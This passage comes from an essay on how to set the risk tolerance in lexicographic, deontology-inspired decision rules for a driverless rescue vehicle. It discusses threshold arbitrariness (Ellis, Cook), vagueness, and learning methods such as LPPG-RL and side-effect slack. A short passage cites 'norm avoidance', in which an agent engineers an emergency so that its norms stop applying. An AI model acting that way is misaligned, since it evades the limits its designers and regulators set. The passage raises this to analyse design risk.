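The agent must be able to reconsider a risk it has ignored. In one of Smith's examples, an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001, so the agent ignores the third outcome. If it then learns that the first won't happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, above the threshold. An agent that had deleted the third outcome from its model could not start considering it again. Smith therefore keeps every outcome in the model and applies the threshold each time the agent decides.

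A probability threshold for single outcomes also causes problems when there are many outcomes. Smith imagines ten million identical-looking pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of giving a friend the poisoned pill is below the threshold, so the agent may ignore it. But the chance of giving the friend any particular painkiller is just as small. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, the agent has to ignore them all and has nothing left to compare. Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. A learner that estimates V by counting accidents would need some other way to judge what is normal.

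A tolerance avoids the difficulty with the pills, because V is one in ten million however finely someone divides the outcomes. It also covers small differences between large risks, but Smith's threshold and Lee-Stronach's cut-off do not. In the earlier case with crowds on both the north and south roads, only the tolerance sends the vehicle south. Neither risk is small enough to ignore, so a strict order still sends the vehicle north and seven more people die.

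## How should the tolerance be set?

The vehicle takes the south road only if its tolerance is at least 0.001, but the designer cannot work out what δ should be from the formula V ≤ V* + δ. Moderate deontology has a similar gap. Its critics ask how much has to be at stake before it is permissible to break a constraint, and why.

### Why fifty lives and not forty-nine?

Cook quotes a question that Alexander asked in 2011: is the threshold for killing 2 lives saved, 20, 200 or 2,000? Anthony Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, had already built an argument around this problem. In his example, terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one hostage, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves a whole planeload. A moderate deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is not. Ellis argues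 that this view seems committed to four claims that can't all be true:

1. At some number of hostages, the murder stops being wrong.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

Ellis defends the second claim by arguing that the two considerations have no common scale. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, whereas the reason to save the hostages is that doing so reduces the evil in the world. Ellis contrasts this with speed limits. People disagree about when a driver may break the limit to get a heart patient to hospital, but they at least know what would count as a good argument, because the limit and the driver's speeding are both meant to protect life and limb.

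The rescue vehicle also faces this problem, even though V and B both count lives. Consequentialists recommend exchanging them one for one, but a deontologist has to multiply V by some factor first, and Ellis's question then applies to that factor.

One reply is that a wise person can judge each case without a formula. Ellis answers that judgement needs considerations to weigh, and that nobody has said which ones would favour one number over another. The appeal to judgement is even less useful to a programmer, who has to enter the number before the cases arise.

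Another approach limits what can count towards the threshold. Cook describes an account by the philosopher Samantha Brennan, on which everyone who benefits must have some minimum at stake, and at least one of them must have as much at stake as the victim. No number of headaches could then justify a murder. Cook objects that the account would also rule out removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs, unless somebody else's arm was also at stake. The account still requires a total benefit high enough to meet the threshold, and Brennan doesn't say what that total is.

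### Ignorance, vagueness and gradual change

Perhaps there is a correct threshold and we don't know where it lies. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment that nobody can identify. He thinks that belief is false but makes sense, because there could be facts about persons that we don't know. But he doubts that we could learn anything more about the harm in Act 27 that would show why the threshold falls there.

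If this reply were right, a programmer could treat the threshold like any other unknown quantity. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 100 lives or 10,000, and the vehicle could save 1,000 people by killing one. If killing past the threshold is only permissible, refusing is never wrong, so the cautious choice is to assume the higher number. But by the same reasoning, a programmer who took absolutism at all seriously would have to assume there was no threshold. If killing past the threshold is required, refusing could also be wrong, so the programmer has to compare the wrong of killing with the wrong of letting people die, which is the comparison the threshold was supposed to settle.

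The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are clearly bald. In the same way, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with no sharp line between them. Ellis accepts that the change could be continuous, since there are cases between murdering someone to save 56 people and murdering someone to save 57, such as saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel. But he says this doesn't help, because placing the change roughly between 50 and 60 needs a reason just as much as placing it at 57.

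*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about which beings matter morally for their own sake. Many theories give this status to any being that has enough of some capacity, such as autonomy. The paper calls a threshold arbitrary if nothing sufficiently justifies its level, and vague if there is no fact about whether certain levels are enough. A vague threshold still has edges, and the objection of arbitrariness applies to them too. The paper adds that vagueness matters more when the stakes are high. Telling a child to play outside until dark is harmless, but using a similarly vague threshold to decide whose interests count is not.

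If the threshold is vague, the programmer has at best a range of defensible tolerances. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, points out that a threshold with unclear borders needs additional principles for the levels within the unclear region. For instance, one could treat them all as below the threshold, put the burden of proof on one side or leave them to an official's discretion. If any tolerance between 0.001 and 0.01 seemed defensible, a rule of treating doubtful risks as forbidden would give 0.001. That result depends on the lower end of the range as well as the rule, and the lower end still needs a justification.

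*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* accepts that the threshold is arbitrary and concludes that less should depend on it. On its "moderate discontinuity view", beings just above and just below the threshold differ only moderately in status, and large differences arise mainly between beings that are far apart. The interests of a being just above the threshold might count twice as much as those of one just below it, but they would not have absolute priority.

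With a tolerance, extra risk just inside the limit doesn't count against an action, and no benefit can justify risk just outside it. A designer who wanted a gentler change could use two weights instead. Suppose the vehicle counts each expected killing as 1,000 lives while V is at most 0.01, and counts any risk above that at 2,000 lives per killing. A journey with a V of 0.0100 then has to save ten people, and one with a V of 0.0101 has to save 10.2. Moving the threshold to 0.009 would raise the second figure only to 11.2, so the threshold's exact position matters much less than it does with a tolerance.

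This vehicle also gives the right answer in all four earlier cases. Gradual change helps the programmer more than the other replies do, but it replaces the tolerance with a trade-off at every level of risk. The two weights in that trade-off also need a justification.

### Amounts, shares and margins of error

The simplest technical rule is a fixed amount, such as 0.005 for every journey. It is easy to state and check, but its effect depends on the roads. To choose a useful number, the designer must know roughly how much the risks will differ. A number chosen for one town may have no effect in another, or may remove the constraint there altogether.

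Setting the tolerance as a share of the best primary value avoids a fixed number, but it allows no slack when the vehicle can stay parked at no risk and the most slack when every road is dangerous.

Which routes a share allows also depends on how the designer writes the score. Suppose one programmer has the vehicle minimise V and another has it maximise 1 − V, the chance that nobody is killed. Both scores rank the routes the same way, so the choice between them makes no difference under a strict lexicographic order. With a share of 5 per cent, however, the first vehicle accepts a V of up to 0.00105, which allows only the ring road. The second starts from the ring road's score of 0.999 and accepts anything above about 0.949. The market street scores 0.950, so the second vehicle takes it, at fifty times the ring road's risk to bystanders.

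A designer could instead match the tolerance to the size of the learner's errors. This is clearly justified as a way to protect tied options from noise, but if the tolerance also determines how much risk is acceptable, the vehicle with the least accurate estimates is allowed the most risk. Suppose the estimates of V have a standard error of 0.0005 in a new vehicle and 0.0001 in an experienced one, and the tolerance is four times the error. The new vehicle has a tolerance of 0.002, so the main road passes its filter about half the time. The experienced one has a tolerance of 0.0004, so the main road almost never passes. Most people would want the new vehicle to be more careful.

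### Can a learner do without the number?

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier policy-gradient methods need thresholds suited to the scale of the rewards, and that choosing them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. Their own method also has a threshold, but they set it to zero by default.

For each objective, their learner calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters would improve that objective fastest. It then looks for the direction d that is closest to the gradient of the lowest-ranked objective and also satisfies

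gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ

for every higher objective i, where gᵢ is the gradient of that objective and εᵢ is the loss allowed. With εᵢ at zero, the learner removes any part of the change that would make a higher objective worse. For example, if driving faster would also bring the car closer to an obstacle, it keeps only the part of the change that doesn't.

This can leave the learner stuck, because sometimes no change helps a lower objective without harming a higher one. Before each update, the learner therefore picks at random how many of the top objectives to work on. If it finds no useful direction, it drops the lowest of these and tries again. With one objective, the search for a direction took about 0.9 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for three general-purpose solvers, but this advantage had disappeared by a hundred objectives.

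Qiu and colleagues tested their learner in a simulated map with an obstacle in the middle. The agent's tasks, in order of priority, were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach a goal. They compared it with the policy-gradient learner from Skalse and colleagues and the one from *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, over ten training runs each. With one goal, the other two learners scored higher for reaching it but failed to avoid the obstacle, while the new learner completed all three tasks. With two goals, the learner from Skalse and colleagues still failed to avoid the obstacle, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to its multiplier settings. The third learner got stuck on the first goal, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing thresholds without prior knowledge. When they swapped the priorities of the two goals,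 their own agent tended to go round the other side of the obstacle.

These results suggest that a designer may not need a tolerance to make learning work, but they provide little evidence about how much risk to tolerate. The agent could reach its goals without entering the obstacle, so it never had to choose between safety and a large benefit. The threshold εᵢ also limits the damage from a single update, not the shortfall of the finished policy. A designer who sets it to zero has chosen to aim for a strict order, without establishing how much risk is acceptable.

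### Who should choose?

Engineers often let the user set the tolerance. This works for the driver in Wray and colleagues' paper, who gives up ten seconds of their own time. It works less well for a rescue vehicle, because the operator would be setting the risk for bystanders, who have no say in it.

Cook would set the tolerance by asking everyone. He thinks moderate deontology is supposed to describe common-sense morality, so people's considered judgements are the right evidence for where its thresholds lie. He also replaces the single threshold with a range, which starts where people on average become unsure what is right and ends where they become sure again. In Ellis's example, the murder might be forbidden before Act 50, optional from Act 50 to Act 100 and required after that. The range allows optional acts, which a learner that must maximise B does not have.

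A designer could run such a survey, but its result would depend on how they averaged the answers. Suppose five people put the threshold at 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 lives. The median is 100 and the mean is about 200,000. If one of the five were an absolutist who said that no number was enough, the mean would be infinite. Cook allows that thresholds may differ between cultures. He believes that every culture would set a high one, but concedes that he has no empirical evidence for this.

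Ellis had already rejected agreement as an answer. He thinks that if everyone said 50 and nobody could explain why, their agreement would be a mystery and would not justify the number. People must also be able to criticise the morality of their own group. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* similarly warns that social conventions could support accounts that discriminate by age, disability or species.

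A more practical difficulty is that Cook's survey would produce a number of lives, whereas a tolerance is an amount of risk. The designer could instead ask how much extra risk a vehicle may impose on bystanders, but people would probably want to know what the journey was for before answering. A fixed tolerance is the same for every journey, so it can't reflect answers that depend on the purpose.

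Ellis's own solution is to treat morality more like law. A legislature that needs a cut-off can use the aim of the law to find a reasonable range, then choose an arbitrary point within it. For the voting age, an example from the paper on moral status, 3 is clearly too low and 30 too high. A narrower range might run from 16 to 21, but no argument shows that the age must be exactly 18. Ellis suggests that moral requirements have the same source and aims as laws, and differ mainly in that legal institutions can't enforce them. Most deontologists would reject this because it gives up the idea that some acts are wrong in themselves. A regulator can use the legislature's procedure without accepting Ellis's account of morality.

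Suppose a regulator wants driverless rescue vehicles to be no more dangerous than human drivers, who kill a bystander on between two and six of every thousand such journeys (these figures are invented). The regulator could reasonably limit the probability of killing a bystander to 0.004 per journey. This limit is absolute, whereas a tolerance is measured from the safest available route and so would allow much more risk when crowds filled every road. The regulator could combine the two by requiring the vehicle to meet the limit whenever it can, and allowing a small tolerance above the safest route's risk when it can't.

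Regulators could also write exceptions in words. In Alcaraz's pipeline, an agent learns by trial and error under a supervisor that weighs arguments from several stakeholders, who might include the agent's user, its manufacturer and the police. These arguments determine whether a norm applies in a situation, so an emergency could suspend a speed limit for a stated reason. The designer still needs a tolerance to set how many expected violations the agent may accept while the norm applies.

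Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to get around its norms, for instance by creating a situation where a norm no longer applies. A tolerance that widens in emergencies has the same risk, because a vehicle could gain more freedom by letting a problem grow into an emergency.

### What would it cost to do no harm?

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, calculate the slack from the task itself. Their agent's model of the world is good enough for its task but leaves out other things, so the agent may do harm that nobody foresaw. The task comes first and avoiding side effects second, so the slack is how much success at the task the agent may give up to do less harm, whereas δ is how much extra risk an agent may accept to do more good.

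The agent first learns which actions have side effects, for example from a person who approves or rejects particular actions, or who stops it and corrects it along the way. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the best expected result on the task with every action allowed.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect, and find the best result again.
3. Set the slack to the difference between the two results.

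If the agent can't complete the task without side effects, the procedure returns an infinite slack. In that case, or if the calculated slack is more than the user will accept, the user has to choose the slack themselves.

In the test task, an agent drives across a grid with puddles. A move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed, and driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, which is worse if a pedestrian is nearby. Suppose the quickest route takes ten moves, three of them through puddles. It costs 10 at high speed and 13 if the agent slows at each puddle, so the slack is 3, unless a detour around the puddles costs less. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that their approach greatly reduced side effects on five test maps.

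An agent with exactly this slack will always choose a harmless policy if there is one, because that policy is within the slack and nothing does better on side effects. Avoiding harm therefore takes priority over the task, however much task performance is lost, even though the task is nominally ranked first. If the rescue vehicle can stay parked, the calculated slack is nine lives, the number it could save by taking the market street, so the vehicle stays parked. The calculation is more useful for estimating how much task performance would be lost by avoiding all harm, before the user decides whether to accept that loss.

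In a moral case, a moderate deontologist compares that loss with the threshold. The loss is five lives for the surgeon in Transplant and millions for Janik. This suggests that a designer could build a moderate agent differently, by keeping the order from Saisubramanian and colleagues, with B first and V second, and setting the slack on B at 1,000 lives. The vehicle would then minimise V among the options that save at most 1,000 fewer people than the best one.

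This vehicle stays parked when the journey would save a thousandth of a life, and also when it would kill one person to save a hundred. It sets out when killing one person would save a million, because far more than 1,000 lives would be lost if it stayed parked. A fixed tolerance on V could not produce all three results. A tolerance can therefore work like a stakes threshold if it applies to the benefit and not to the violations. This fits Cook's description of moderate deontology, on which constraints are absolute until the stakes reach the threshold.

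The new rule also has faults. It doesn't adjust the threshold for risk, so the vehicle refuses a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone even to save a hundred people. It also doesn't adjust for the number of killings, so the vehicle would kill 1,000 people if that were the only way to save 1,001. If the vehicle may randomise, it would, oddly, stay parked one time in a thousand in the case with a million lives at stake, since this lowers V and loses only 1,000 lives on average, which the slack allows.

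### Do violations inside the tolerance still count?

The designer could also set a minimum number of lives saved per additional killing, say 500, and loosen the tolerance on V for as long as doing so met that minimum. For the three original routes, this gives a tolerance of 0.002, because only the switch to the main road meets the minimum. If 60 people were stranded beyond the market instead of nine, the tolerance would rise to 0.049. The designer would have to recalculate the tolerance for every set of routes. The vehicle would always take the route with the highest B − 500V, so the minimum would determine the choice and the tolerance would only express the result.

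None of the other rules for setting a tolerance on V specifies what B should count. The table shows three ways to score the benefit in the first of the four earlier cases, where the vehicle could endanger a bystander for almost no gain.

| Option | V | People rescued: B | Rescued minus killed: B − V | B − 1,000V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set out | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.004 | −4.999 |

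Under a strict order, the vehicle stays parked whichever score the designer uses. More generally, replacing the secondary score B with B − kV, for any number k, never changes the choice under a strict order, because the secondary score matters only between options with the same V, and the change subtracts the same amount from each.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the vehicle sets out if B counts people rescued and stays parked under the other two scores. The result can also depend on k. If the journey saved one person, the vehicle would set out with k at 1, where the journey scores 0.995, and stay parked with k at 1,000, where it scores −4.

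The designer therefore can't use a person's strict preferences to choose among the three scores, because all three represent those preferences equally well. Hausner's theorem doesn't help either, since it guarantees only that some list of utilities exists. A programmer might add a small collision penalty to the secondary reward to speed up training. This would not change the ideal policy under a strict order, but with a tolerance it could change which risks the vehicle takes.

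Changes to the units of V are easier to deal with. If the designer measures V in deaths per thousand journeys, a tolerance of 0.005 deaths per journey becomes 5 and nothing else changes. But if V also counts injuries, each as a tenth of a death, a tolerance of 0.005 allows either 0.005 extra deaths or 0.05 extra injuries per journey. By choosing that weight, the designer has set a rate of exchange between deaths and injuries within the constraint itself.

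The choice of k determines how much, if at all, violations inside the tolerance matter. Someone who thinks that very small risks don't wrong anyone might set k at 0, but the vehicle would then ignore the bystander's death. Counting her death like anyone else's requires a k of at least 1. Moderate deontologists think that a constraint always has great weight, so they would want a k close to their threshold, such as 1,000. The tolerance would then cap the risk, while k gave heavy weight to any risk below the cap. But the cap adds little when the alternative is to stay parked, because that weight already rules out every journey that saves too few people for its risk. The only other journeys that the tolerance excludes are ones that a moderate deontologist would allow.
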